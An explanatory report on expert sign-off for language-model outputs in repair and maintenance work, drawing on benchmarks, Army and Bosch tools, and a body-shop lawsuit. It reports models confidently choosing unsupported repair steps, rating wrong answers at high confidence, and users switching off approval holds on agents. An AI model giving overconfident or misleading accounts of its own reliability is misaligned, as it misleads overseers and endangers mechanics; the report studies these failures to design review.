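# Expert sign-off for language-model outputs in repair and engineering work, and how to mark outputs that nobody has verified

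## The rule to approve or flag, and the study it comes from

Language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, now suggest what is wrong with a machine, what a part consists of, how tight a bolt should be and which repair step comes next. Some of these suggestions are wrong, and a mechanic who acts on a wrong one can get hurt or wreck the equipment. One safeguard is expert sign-off, a recorded decision by a competent and authorised person that others may use a specific output for a specific purpose. An output is unverified until an authorised person has checked it against an authoritative source or the equipment itself.

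In *Made of Steel?*, Eichel, Schlipf and Schulte im Walde (2023) proposed an early version of the rule for vehicle repair. They recommended that an expert approve a model's predictions, or that someone flag them, before a downstream application (any later program or task) uses them as input. They wrote that their method was prone to error and that an incorrect repair procedure could damage objects or endanger people.

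The recommendation is one sentence in the paper's ethics statement. The three computational linguists did not test it, and nobody in the study approved or flagged anything for a working garage. The sentence does not define an expert or a flag. Because it joins the two options with "or", a flagged prediction may still reach the workbench, with the checking left to whoever reads the flag. The study's numbers are more useful than the recommendation's wording because they show how often experts accept a model's predictions and how often they disagree with one another.

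### How the study produced its predictions

Mechanics often trace a fault by reasoning from what a part is made of. Workshops have plenty of data on components but little on their materials. Eichel and colleagues wanted to fill that gap automatically, and presented their work at a computational linguistics conference in Dubrovnik in May 2023. Bosch, the German maker of car parts and workshop equipment, gave them 7,069 component names compiled by experts and a repair manual of about 800,000 tokens (words and fragments of words). All but 155 of the names have several words, such as "seat heating switch led". Some entries, such as "road test", don't name physical objects.

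The main model was RoBERTa, a 2019 model with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by present standards. It fills in blanks rather than holding a conversation. Its input is a sentence with a missing word, and its output is a set of words that could fit, each with a probability.

The team collected 18 phrases that express composition, among them "consist of", "contain" and "be made of". They wrote each phrase in 28 variants, using singular and plural forms, quantifiers such as "most", adverbs such as "usually", and openings such as "when used in a vehicle". This made 504 queries per component. The team took the five most probable words from each query, which gave 2,520 predictions per component, and then removed numbers, punctuation and uninformative words.

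The researchers then had to reduce 2,520 predictions to a list of five. They tried three ways of ranking the words in a trial on 100 components, and one researcher judged the results. When they ranked words by highest single probability, 18% of the listed words were right. Ranking by average probability got only 8% right and brought up "dna", "food" and "death". Counting how often a word recurred across the queries got 42% right, so the team used the count and ignored the probabilities. A material therefore reached the final list because it filled the blank under many different wordings. That is some evidence that the material is correct, though a model can repeat a mistake just as consistently.

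One of the paper's examples is the engine valves rocker arm, a small lever that helps to open a valve in an engine. Before further training, RoBERTa listed its materials as wood, metal, steel, bones and legs. The last two relate to the limb, not the engine part. After the team trained the model further on the Bosch manual, the list became steel, metal, parts, aluminium and plastic. This list is clearly better, but in one respect it is harder to check, because no mechanic would act on "legs", while judging "plastic" takes some knowledge of valve gear. The list also mixes general and specific terms (steel is a metal), and the method did not separate a part's main material from a coating or an insert.

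### What three experts accepted

No answer key existed for the materials of vehicle components, so the team recruited three people with long experience working with vehicle repair data, none of them affiliated with Bosch. They worked remotely, using a web form that covered 100 components. For each component, the form listed up to 18 materials pooled from all five systems under test, without identifying the system that produced each one. The experts ticked every material they found plausible, and could answer "none of these" or say that they did not know. They took about an hour and a half on average, or a little under a minute per component.

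The RoBERTa model trained on manuals performed best. For 93% of components, at least one of its five predictions was plausible to at least one expert. This test is generous because a list passes even if four of its words are absurd and only one expert accepts the fifth. Someone who has to act on a particular word needs the rate per prediction, which is much lower. Of the model's individual predictions, 62% satisfied at least one expert and 28% satisfied all three. The table converts the published percentages into counts per 100 predictions.

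| System | All three experts accepted | One or two accepted | Nobody accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, further trained on the repair manual | 28 | 34 | 38 |
| RoBERTa, further trained on Wikipedia articles about the components | 24 | 32 | 44 |
| DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version, further trained on the manual | 23 | 30 | 47 |
| RoBERTa, unadapted | 24 | 25 | 51 |
| Basilisk, an older pattern-matching program | 14 | 31 | 55 |

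Suppose a garage asked one of these three experts to sign off 100 predictions from the best model. Any of the three would pass 28 and stop 38. The outcome for the other 34 would depend on which expert signed, because only one or two of the three would pass each of them. The average expert would therefore pass between 39 and 51 of the 100.

Agreement between pairs of experts supports the same conclusion. For this model, the three pairs agreed at rates of 85%, 78% and 74%, which Eichel and colleagues call substantial. That is probably true for building a dataset. But if the figures are read as plain percentages, replacing one signer with another would change between 15 and 26 decisions in every 100, which is a lot for a procedure meant to settle whether an output is fit for use.

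Better training text did not solve this problem. The RoBERTa version trained on manuals produced 13 more predictions per 100 that at least one person accepted than unadapted RoBERTa did, but nine of those 13 were disputed. Counting only predictions that everyone accepted, the differences between the RoBERTa variants were not statistically significant.

The right-hand column of the table also needs care, because a material that nobody ticked is not a proven error. An expert who did not know the answer also ticked nothing. A tick is not strong evidence of truth either. *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* (Eichel and Schulte im Walde, 2024), a later study of general English sentences, found that crowd workers leaned towards "plausible" and disagreed more about implausible events. Mechanics may well be stricter, but it is still easy to answer yes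 when asked whether something is plausible.

### Plausible for the kind of part, true of this part

The experts also had only a component's name, with no particular vehicle, so they were judging whether that kind of part could be made of a given material. A mechanic needs to know what the part on a specific vehicle is made of, and cannot tell from the name alone what the manufacturer or model year is, or whether a previous owner fitted a substitute.

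iFixit's *Introducing FixBot*, the launch post for a repair chatbot, has two good illustrations. On an iPad 2 the glass and the display are separate pieces, so an owner with cracked glass and a working picture can replace the glass alone. On newer iPads the two form one assembly. "Replace the glass" is thus sound advice for some iPads and a wasted order for others. The post's writer also describes six trips to buy wheel bearings for a boat trailer, which ended with the discovery that its axle takes bearings of two different sizes. Any bearing chart would have listed plausible sizes. iFixit is promoting its own product here, and it contrasts FixBot with general chatbots that may confuse one device with another. But it also concedes that where it has no guide for a device, FixBot draws partly on information from similar models, which is the same substitution.

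Newer models give more plausible answers, but this gap remains. In *Large Language Models as a Tool for Mining Object Knowledge*, An and Schubert used GPT-4 Turbo to list the parts and materials of 2,313 common household and public objects. About 88% of the ratings they collected from online workers called the materials "likely". The workers were laypeople, and "likely" again meant plausible for the type of object. An and Schubert expect models to be less reliable in technical domains. The gap also exists for repair steps. In *DiagFlowBench*, Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026) found that models seldom invented a step but often chose a real one that did not fit what the operator had reported.

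An expert deciding whether to approve an output should therefore consider what it will be used for. The expert could reasonably approve "aluminium" as an entry in a catalogue of candidate materials for rocker arms, but reject it as a basis for choosing how to weld a particular rocker arm.

### Two senses of "unsupervised"

Eichel and colleagues traced the risk of error to "unsupervised learning methods". *Unsupervised learning*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines the term as machine learning in which a model learns from patterns in unlabelled data. RoBERTa is trained this way. The training program hides some of the words in a text (15% in the Stuttgart team's runs) and adjusts the model to get better at restoring them. The text supplies the missing words, but nobody has labelled the sentences true or false, or marked which material is correct for which part.

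In everyday speech, "unsupervised" means that something runs with nobody watching, which is independent of whether a model learned from labelled answers. The 2023 models learned without labelled answers, but three researchers watched them run. A model trained entirely on labelled answers could run unattended in a depot overnight. Sign-off adds a person to check the outputs but doesn't change how the model was trained.

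A developer who has labelled answers can set some aside, run the model on them and count the errors before anyone relies on it. Without labelled answers, the error rate is unknown until experts judge a sample, which is why the Stuttgart team needed its three raters. Today's chatbots also learn from human ratings and worked examples, but these seldom include the right answers for one site's pumps or one garage's cars, so whoever deploys the model still has to measure its error rate.

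A sample's results also apply only to outputs that resemble it. The team tested 100 of the 7,069 components, chosen to balance the lengths of their names. Sixty of the 100 had names of one or two words, compared with about a quarter of the full list, and the models did best on those names. The 93% is therefore probably too high for the whole catalogue, even by the study's generous test.

### From single words to whole jobs

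The Stuttgart team tried GPT-3, a forerunner of today's chatbots, and dropped it because its output was too noisy. That judgement is already out of date. Bosch, which supplied the 2023 data, planned to add an AI assistant to its workshop diagnostic software at the end of 2026. According to Bosch's *Efficiently find the right repair solution*, a mechanic enters a fault code or a few keywords, and the assistant suggests a repair or finds the relevant document, using Bosch's repair instructions and manufacturers' data.

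The US Army already has such a tool in the field. During tests in 2025, soldiers gave the tool an equipment stock number and a description of the fault, which could be as brief as "screen broke", and received step-by-step instructions for diagnosis and repair (Chmielewski and Murphy, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Maintenance tool undergoes successful unit testing*). The Army has since opened the tool to other services and plans to extend it to depots (Chmielewski, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Maintenance making strides in FY26*).

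"Prediction" now has to cover any statement a model produces that could be true or false of the equipment, such as a material, the cause of a fault, a torque value or a repair step, and not only a word in a blank. The statement need not concern the future. One page of instructions may hold dozens of predictions, and approving the page means approving all of them. If ten steps each had an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole sequence would be right only about 60% of the time. Real steps are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide to how small error rates add up. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* that six recent models still make errors.

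Some systems go further and act on their own predictions. These agents are models that run programs and use other software to finish a task. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) describes an IBM agent for chillers, the machines that supply cooling water to large buildings. The agent takes a request in plain English, writes and runs code to analyse years of maintenance records, and recommends new work orders. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agents for manufacturing, covers software that draws up maintenance schedules, coordinates spare parts and generates work orders from an inspection robot's observations. The 2023 rule was meant for a list of words, which somebody would presumably read before doing anything. For an agent, the rule has to cover the code the agent runs and the orders it places.

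### The path from output to repair

An organisation can require approval of a model's output, or mark it as unverified, at any of several stages before the physical work begins.

| Stage | What the prediction has become | Where a control can go |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Text, a label or program code | The software gives every output the status "unverified" by default |
| Display or storage | An answer on a screen, a field in a form, a database entry | The software withholds the output until an expert approves it, or shows its status beside it |
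| Commitment | A work order, a parts order, a schedule | The order cannot go out without a named approver |
| Physical work | A part removed, a bolt tightened | The mechanic stops at steps that still carry the mark and has them checked |
| Return to service | A machine back in use | An inspector examines the finished job |

An early check takes little work per use because one approval can serve many jobs, but the person who gives it isn't looking at a particular machine and can judge little more than whether the output is plausible. At the bench, a mechanic can read the part number and open the casing, but by then the customer is waiting and the wrong part may already have arrived. The final inspection is too late to catch some errors, because a bolt tightened to the wrong value can look exactly like a good one.

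The Army's arrangement has a person at two of these stages. The tool fills in an inspection form that the soldier can edit, and *CECOM ILSC AIAM team brings AI maintenance tool to Soldiers* (Chmielewski, 2026) explains that a case the tool cannot resolve goes to a human specialist, who sees the full history. This hand-over catches visible failures, but it cannot replace sign-off because a wrong answer that appears to resolve the fault never reaches the specialist. Chmielewski also credits human oversight with keeping the tool "100 percent accurate" but gives no measurement. The tool draws on technical manuals, some of them decades old, and the article describes a dashboard for their errors and omissions. An output that matches the manual can therefore still be wrong.

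Agents can remove the natural pauses between a diagnosis and the action that follows it. The U.S. Army's *Army previews apps that put supply chain power into Soldier's hands* describes a planned application that would let a soldier who finds a fault during an inspection order a part on the same device, with AI assistance. With a paper manual, someone had to take the diagnosis to the parts desk and might have reconsidered it on the way. Software that combines diagnosis and ordering needs a deliberate hold between them, but users can switch such holds off. In software development, where agents are most common, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study which found that new users of the company's coding agent approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users give the agent more freedom as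 they gain experience.

Other outputs affect the work without reaching a mechanic directly. Zhou and Patel used a language model and an international standard to draw up 137 failure and maintenance codes for chillers, then attached the codes to old work orders that had none. An engineer could review the 137 codes in a day or so, but checking that each old work order received the right code is a much larger task. The agent's functions then count the codes, look for recurring failures and forecast upcoming jobs. Because the codes have been combined into totals by then, nobody reading the forecast can pick out a wrong assignment unless the database stores each assignment's status with it.

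## What goes wrong when unchecked outputs are used

The harm from a wrong output depends a good deal on the kind of mistake. A wrong failure code in a maintenance database may only distort a forecast, but a wrong instruction at the bench can lead a technician to strip a thread, wipe a disk or start a fire. Some kinds of mistake are also much easier to spot by reading the output than others.

### Seven kinds of error

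The most obvious error is a wrong value or unit. If a manual calls for 30 newton metres on a bolt and the model's answer gives 30 foot-pounds, a mechanic who follows the answer will apply about 36% too much torque. Confusing inch-pounds with foot-pounds is worse because they differ by a factor of 12.

Advice can also be wrong because it applies to a different variant of the equipment. *CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a test of models on aircraft maintenance, reproduces a manual entry about an autothrottle, the system that sets an aircraft's engine thrust. The "arm" light works differently on control panels made by Honeywell and Rockwell Collins. On the Honeywell panel, the light is dimmer in daylight and stays dark when the mechanic sets the test switch. A mechanic who follows advice for the Rockwell Collins panel could therefore replace a working part.

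Sometimes the advice is out of date. If a pump maker changes the specified grease after a run of bearing failures, a model that learned from the old manual may still recommend the old grease, and many old web pages will still list it. The advice can only be confirmed against the approved source, which is the document that has authority for the job, such as the manufacturer's current repair manual.

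A missing step or warning is harder to spot than a false statement, because every sentence in the answer may be true. An answer can correctly describe how to lift a swollen battery out of a phone but leave out that a pierced lithium-ion cell can catch fire. Safety training slides from Michigan Tech similarly describe the most dangerous AI drafts as 80% correct but missing the controls that keep people alive. The 80% is a teaching figure that nobody measured.

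An unchecked output may include every step of a repair but put them in the wrong order. Disk repair tools write to the drive they work on, so a technician with a failing drive copies it first and tries repairs on the copy. Running the repair before making the copy can destroy the files the customer wanted back.

A model may also invent a source, such as a service bulletin with a believable number. Anyone who looks for the bulletin will soon find that it doesn't exist, but a busy mechanic may take the number as proof that somebody has already checked the source.

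Finally, a model can give correct instructions based on a wrong diagnosis. *CAMB* describes a case involving human mechanics. On 5 April a crew reported that their weather radar showed clouds in a clear sky. Mechanics replaced the control panel and the transceiver, but the next crew saw the same thing. At the following stop, mechanics found burn marks near the antenna and replaced the antenna and its drive unit, but the complaints continued. On 14 April they moved the transceiver to another aircraft, and the fault went with it. The antenna work may have been flawless, and a reviewer checking the instructions for it against the manual would have found nothing to correct.

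### Six models on 991 repair questions

Rahman and colleagues report the fullest results for household devices. Their June 2026 benchmark uses 991 questions from Reddit: 350 on data recovery, 335 on phones and 306 on computers. They dropped posts that made no sense without a photograph. In each field, a technician with more than ten years' experience wrote the reference answers and could consult the most popular Reddit replies. A second technician then reviewed the answers. The reviewers revised only 31 of the 991. The technicians agreed far more closely than the vehicle experts in the 2023 materials study, although it is easier to accept a colleague's finished answer than to arrive at the same one independently.

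Six models answered every question in English and in Bangla. A seventh, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the answers on four criteria. It scored correctness from 1 to 5 against the technician's answer, and completeness and practicality on the same scale without that reference. It rated safety yes or no, based on whether a non-expert could follow the advice without much risk of damage, electrical danger or other harm.

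The table shows the percentage of English answers that passed on safety. It combines the published scores for each category of fault, weighted by the number of questions.

| Model | Data recovery | Computer repair | Phone repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96 | 88 | 75 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 85 | 79 | 57 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76 | 76 | 47 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 67 | 40 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 66 | 36 | 13 |
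| Claude 4.6 | 51 | 47 | 18 |

GPT-5.4 scored 0.88 for safety on computer repair in English, one of the better results, but about one answer in eight still failed. On phone repair, three of the six models scored below 0.25 in both English and Bangla. Phone repair involves lithium-ion batteries, heat, adhesives and fragile connectors, so there are more ways to do harm. Scores were mostly lower in Bangla, where GPT-5.4 scored 0.76 on computer repair. A workshop therefore shouldn't assume that results from English tests apply to the language its mechanics use.

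Across all 11,892 answers, correctness and safety were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.10 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest correctness scores in most settings, yet its advice was judged safe more often than that of three more accurate models. The grading may explain some of this, since the judge had a reference answer for correctness but no reference for safety. But on these figures, an expert who has confirmed that an answer is technically accurate can't assume it is safe to follow.

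An answer can also easily look complete to a reader who has nothing to compare it with. GPT-5.4's English answers on data recovery averaged 4.8 out of 5 for completeness when the judge saw only the answer. They averaged 3.4 for correctness when the judge could compare each answer with a technician's, and a 3 on that scale means that the answer misses important technical points.

The researchers also read low-scoring answers themselves. GPT-5.4 sometimes recommended running disk repair tools before copying the drive, or suggested software tools when the fault was physical. For phone repairs, it described hazardous battery work without saying where an amateur should stop. For computer repairs, it gave long lists of commands and didn't identify the most likely next step or say when a board wasn't worth repairing. Claude 4.6 often gave too little warning about batteries, liquid damage and power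 faults. Llama 4 Maverick tended to leave out the instruction to copy the drive.

These failures are firmer evidence than the ranking, because the judge was a model from the same company as the winner, GPT-5.4, which may have helped it. Each model had to answer in one concise paragraph, which left little room for warnings. It also had only one turn and couldn't ask a question or see a photograph, whereas a technician would usually want to know more before answering. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since, so the percentages probably overstate the errors of today's best models.

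### When the technician reports something the procedure leaves out

An obvious remedy for a model's patchy knowledge is to give it the approved procedure. Gil de Avalle and colleagues tested this with 50 troubleshooting flowcharts from a manufacturer's maintenance documents, after removing everything that identified the company. The charts average 31 steps and cover faults such as drifting conveyor belts and robots that misplace parts. A language model wrote the technician's side of 1,676 conversations, in pairs. In one conversation of each pair, the technician reports only things the chart covers, and in the other, the technician also brings up something the chart has no branch for.

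In one example, a technician following a chart has to check whether a part sits correctly on its insert. The technician reports that it does, but that the insert has a crack the procedure doesn't mention. The ten models tested had the whole chart in their instructions, along with a rule not to suggest a step when the technician's report matched nothing in the chart. The right reply is to say the procedure doesn't cover the crack, ask for more detail, or pass the case to somebody else.

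The models named the correct next step 70% to 85% of the time when the technician followed the chart. When the technician departed from it, the models invented a step in only 2.2% to 8.6% of replies, but in 15.7% to 67.4% they chose a real step that nothing in the technician's report supported. The researchers call this error forced mapping. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, correctly declined to choose a step in 81% of cases, and the worst, Qwen3 30B, did so in 27%.

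The models did worst on reports that resembled the procedure. For symptoms the chart could have covered but didn't, such as a new scoring mark on a guide rail, forced mapping ranged from 24% to 78%. Most models had little trouble with unrelated questions, such as where to find the rules for isolating a machine from its power supply. A misapplied step appears in the manual word for word, so a program that only checks whether the step exists will pass it.

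On the turn after an error, the models named the right step only 1% to 9% of the time. The test is harsh here because the scripted technician continues along the original path regardless of what the model has just advised. A real technician might object to the wrong advice or might already be following it.

Better instructions helped somewhat. The researchers rewrote the prompt to make deciding whether to hold back the main task, and tested it on the three models that already held back most often. Forced mapping fell to between 9% and 12%. The study is limited because its conversations are synthetic, its flowcharts come from one manufacturer, and its ten models include none of 2026's strongest. The replies were also rated by a model, though it came from a company with no model in the test, and its ratings closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 100 replies.

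### Aircraft questions without the manual

*CAMB* gives an idea of how well models answer from memory. Its largest part is 7,969 multiple-choice questions, most of them grouped by aircraft. One sample question asks which compartment holds a certain power control unit, with four options and no documentation. The best model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, got 68.87% right. It scored 82% on mechanical questions about the Airbus A320, one of the world's most common airliners, but 54% on those about the Hawker 800XP, a business jet, probably because far more has been written about the A320. Anyone buying a tool based on its average score should therefore ask how well it does on the least common machine they work on.

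A version of the winning model built to reason before answering scored lower, at 63.44%. Zhang and colleagues suspect gaps in its knowledge, which makes sense because reasoning alone can't establish where a manufacturer installed a part.

The benchmark also includes 50 real faults on Boeing 737s and A320s, laid out as trees of possible causes, and the model has to propose the next branch. Scores on this task ranged from 26 to 58 out of 100. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Current models with a manual to search should do much better, although the gap between common and rare equipment may well persist.

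### Reading diagrams

Repair work also depends on wiring diagrams, exploded drawings and photographs of damage, and a model that does well with text may still misread a picture. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops and enclosed regions. GPT-5.5, the best of the six in July 2026, solved nine (11%), while three people averaged 96%. Claude Fable 5, which does well on reasoning and coding tests, solved three.

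A mechanic following one wire across a crowded diagram uses much the same skill as counting loops. Newer models may have closed part of the gap, but a site can find out how well a model reads its drawings only by testing it on some of them.

### A glued roof in Dallas

Nobody got hurt in any of these tests. A repair done without AI gives a better idea of what happens when a machine is repaired using the wrong procedure. After a hail claim in 2012, John Eagle Collision Center, a body shop in Dallas, glued a replacement roof onto a 2010 Honda Fit. Honda's specification called for more than 100 welds (104 according to Sports Car Market, 108 according to Freedman and Kushma (2017)).

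Matthew and Marcia Seebachan later bought the car. In December 2013 they had a collision in which the car caught fire and the roof collapsed, trapping them inside with burns and crushing injuries (Associated Press, 2017). They sued, and the case went to a jury in Dallas County in 2017. According to the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' organisation, experts testified that the couple would probably have suffered only minor injuries if the roof had been welded. Other evidence showed that neither they nor the dealership that sold them the car could have detected the glue.

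The shop's manager admitted under oath before the trial that the repair did not follow the manufacturer's specification, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Bodyshop ordered to pay $31.5m in damages*. The shop's staff still defended the repair, telling the jury that glue was better than welding and that the trade accepted it. The defence also argued that the roof was only a panel and not part of the car's structure. The jury found against the shop by ten votes to two. It put 75% of the fault on the shop and 25% on the other driver, and awarded about $41.94 million, making the shop's share roughly $31.5 million. The parties settled soon afterwards under a high/low agreement, which sets a minimum and a maximum payment, so the shop may have paid a different sum.

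The couple also sued the insurer State Farm, alleging that it had pushed the shop into repairing the car that way. Autobody News' *John Eagle Collision Center Faced Consequences for Not Following OEM Repair Procedures* reports that they settled that case in October 2018 on undisclosed terms.

Shops do glue on outer panels, as the adhesive maker 3M noted in its guidelines, though it told them to follow the car manufacturer's recommendations. An experienced person might therefore mark the prediction "Bond the roof with structural adhesive" as plausible, even though it was wrong for this car. Approval by the shop's own experts would have prevented the injuries only if one of them had compared the method with Honda's manual and accepted its instructions. A warning on the shop's computer would not have reached the Seebachans, who weren't customers when the shop did the work.

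### Harm from AI-written instructions

There is much less evidence that AI-written instructions have hurt people. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reports a survey of workers and safety professionals by Tradesafe, a company that sells safety products. Of the workers, 36% had seen AI-generated safety documents with outdated requirements, vague instructions, incorrect information or missing steps, and 20% had seen an adverse outcome associated with such an error. Only 23% of the safety professionals said that these documents get an independent review.

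Tradesafe has a commercial interest in people worrying about safety, and the reliability of its figures depends on how many people it surveyed and how it found them, which the percentages alone don't show. The 20% is not an injury rate, because an "adverse outcome" might be a failed audit or a lost finger, and ten people on one shift can all witness the same accident. The 23% is more informative because it concerns ordinary practice, which safety professionals are in a good position to know about. It also suggests that managers who assume somebody has checked a document will often be wrong.

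In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI to write drug specifications, procedures and production records. The agency found that the company had failed to review them for accuracy and compliance, according to EHS Today's *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?* The finding concerns drug-manufacturing paperwork and does not establish that anyone was harmed.

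None of this evidence identifies anyone injured by following a model's repair advice. The benchmarks graded text that nobody acted on, and the survey recorded what people remembered seeing. The absence of known injuries is weak reassurance, because the cause of a repair injury can be hard to trace. The Seebachans' lawyer first sued Honda and switched to the body shop only after learning about the repair. An investigator who finds an overtightened bolt may never learn whether the mechanic got the torque figure from a manual, a colleague or a chatbot.

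## Deciding which outputs go to an expert

An expert who had to approve everything a model wrote would have little time for other work, so an organisation needs a way to choose which outputs to send. It can first assign each kind of output a consequence class, which grades the harm that would follow if the output were wrong and somebody acted on it. Within each class, it can then use a confidence score to decide which outputs an expert sees. Starting with the score is dangerous, because a model's torque figure for a brake caliper bolt can get the same score as a page number.

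### Grading outputs by consequence

An output's class depends on how severe the harm from an error could be, whether anyone could undo that harm, and whether a later test would reveal the error in time. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) uses a similar scheme for engineering safety-critical systems, which classifies uses of language models by the model's autonomy, the impact of its output and how observable that output is.

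Two equally severe errors can differ in whether a later test would catch them. Suppose one wrong output leads a mechanic to wire a pump motor so that it runs backwards, and another leads the mechanic to leave a coupling bolt too loose. Either error could wreck the pump. Running the motor for a few seconds will reveal the first, but the loose bolt may hold for a month.

The table shows how a repair business might grade some common outputs. The grades are examples, and a site would have to adjust them to its own equipment.

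| Output | Likely result if it is wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Would a later test reveal it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manual page for a job | A few lost minutes | Yes | Yes, when the mechanic reads the page | Low |
| A failure code for an old work order | A distorted forecast | Yes, if the database keeps the original | Seldom | Middle |
| A part number for an order | Delay and expense | Usually | Usually, when the mechanic tries to fit the part | Middle |
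| The probable cause of a fault | Wasted labour and parts | Usually | Usually, because the fault comes back | Middle |
| The order of steps in a data recovery | Permanent loss of files | No | Only after the loss | High |
| A step for isolating a machine from its power supply | Electric shock or crushing | No | Only if the mechanic tests for voltage first | High |
| A torque value for a wheel, brake or engine bolt | Failure in service | Only before the failure | Seldom | High |
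| A structural repair method | Injury or death in a crash | Only before the crash | Seldom | High |

An output in the low class can go straight to the user, marked as unverified. In the middle class, the confidence score determines whether an expert reviews the output. An expert signs off every output in the high class, whatever its score, though the score can help decide which ones the expert reads first.

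People have to set the classes in advance. If the model graded its own outputs, one grading mistake could let a wrong torque value skip expert review. The class depends on how the output will be used, so "aluminium" gets a higher class in welding instructions than in a materials catalogue. A page of instructions takes the class of the most dangerous prediction on it, so a single torque value sends the whole page to an expert.

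### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the probability that an output is right, E the cost of acting on it if it is wrong, R the cost of a review, and d the share of errors that the reviewer catches. If nobody reviews the output, the expected loss is

(1 − p) × E

If somebody does, the organisation pays for the review and still suffers from the errors that the reviewer misses:

R + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × E

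The second figure is smaller than the first when

R < (1 − p) × d × E

In words, review pays when it costs less than the loss it prevents on average.

Suppose that a review costs 50, an error costs 50,000 and the reviewer catches 70% of errors. If p is the probability that an output is correct, the review prevents an average loss of 35,000 × (1 − p). That is more than the review costs unless p is above about 0.9986, so an output could skip review only if fewer than about one in 700 outputs like it were wrong. The threshold for p falls quickly as errors become cheaper.

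| Cost of an error | An output could skip review if p is above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 |
| 50,000 | 0.9986 |

Few organisations could show that their model is reliable enough to meet the last threshold. To be 95% sure that fewer than one in 700 outputs are wrong, they would have to check about 2,100 similar outputs and find no errors. This is the practical reason why a high score never exempts a high-class output from expert review.

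The formula treats p as a true probability, but a model's score may not be one. It uses a single figure for E, although a wrong torque value may do no damage on one job and kill someone on another, and an organisation may refuse to put a price on a death. It also assumes that correcting a caught error costs nothing, that the reviewer never rejects a correct output, and that d stays the same however many outputs the reviewer has to read. Reviewers' detection rates vary, so a site should measure d rather than guess it.

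When d is low, fewer outputs qualify for review. If the reviewer catches only 20% of errors, the threshold in the example drops from 0.9986 to 0.995. This is mathematically correct because a poor review prevents less harm, but the sensible response is to improve the review or stop using the model for that job.

Even a fairly good review leaves much of the risk. At p = 0.95, the expected loss is 2,500 without review and 800 with it, and 750 of that 800 comes from errors the reviewer misses. Looking up the value in the manual is better if a mechanic can do it reliably for less than 800.

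*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea behind the threshold to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should decline to answer, given the penalties for an error and for a refusal. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, tested a version of this idea on a public collection of 47,837 IT help desk requests, which software had to sort into eight categories. Gupta assumed a penalty of 0 for a correct assignment, 1 for having a person sort the request, and 5 for a wrong assignment.

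A simple statistical classifier that sorted every test ticket itself cost 0.763 per ticket. On these assumptions, sending every ticket to a person would have cost more, at 1 per ticket. When the classifier kept only the tickets on which it scored at least 0.60, about 30% of tickets went to a person, the cost fell to 0.472, and the share of wrong assignments fell from 15.3% to 3.5%. Gupta also tried 16 combinations of costs, and in 14 of them selective review cost less than using only the classifier or only people.

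These results show that a middle course can have a much lower cost than either extreme when errors are inconvenient but not dangerous. The results don't transfer directly to a workshop, because Gupta chose the costs for illustration and assumed that the person never makes a mistake.

### Where the scores come from

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models from six companies 41 questions about finance and insurance documents and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When GPT-5.6-sol had only the relevant documents, it rated every answer at least 90, with an average of about 98, but only 83% of the answers were right.

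Fable 5's scores were closer to its actual accuracy. Among the answers it scored at 90 or more, the average score was 94.5 and 95% were right. But only 65% of the 20 answers it scored in the 80s were right, and a threshold might well fall in that range. Sánchez's grading program marked some correct answers as wrong because of their wording, so the models were probably less overconfident than these figures suggest.

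A newer model does not necessarily judge its own answers better. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two models did better than the human tester, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. The wording of the request can also change a model's confidence rating. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), Meyer, Rossi and colleagues had models rate the same answers again using equivalent prompts. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, between 4% and 9% of the decisions changed.

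Another method is to run the model several times and count how often it gives the same answer. This can expose guesses, which tend to vary between runs, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 runs on graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its runs, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

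GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were hard, so a current model's error rate should be lower. But the remaining errors may be harder to detect, because current models usually reason before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning reduced mistakes, but in all ten comparisons it made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match.

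Findings differ on which signal is better. On 100 trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement across three extra runs. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports the opposite for a small model that runs on the user's own device. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99%, and only agreement across five runs was a reliable guide to correctness on both factual and reasoning questions. A site therefore has to test both signals on its own outputs.

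Both kinds of score need calibration before they can go into the cost formula. Calibrating a score means comparing it with the actual results for a set of checked outputs and adjusting it so that, for example, about 90% of outputs scored 0.9 are right. This can correct scores that are too high overall, but it can't make them better at separating right outputs from wrong ones.

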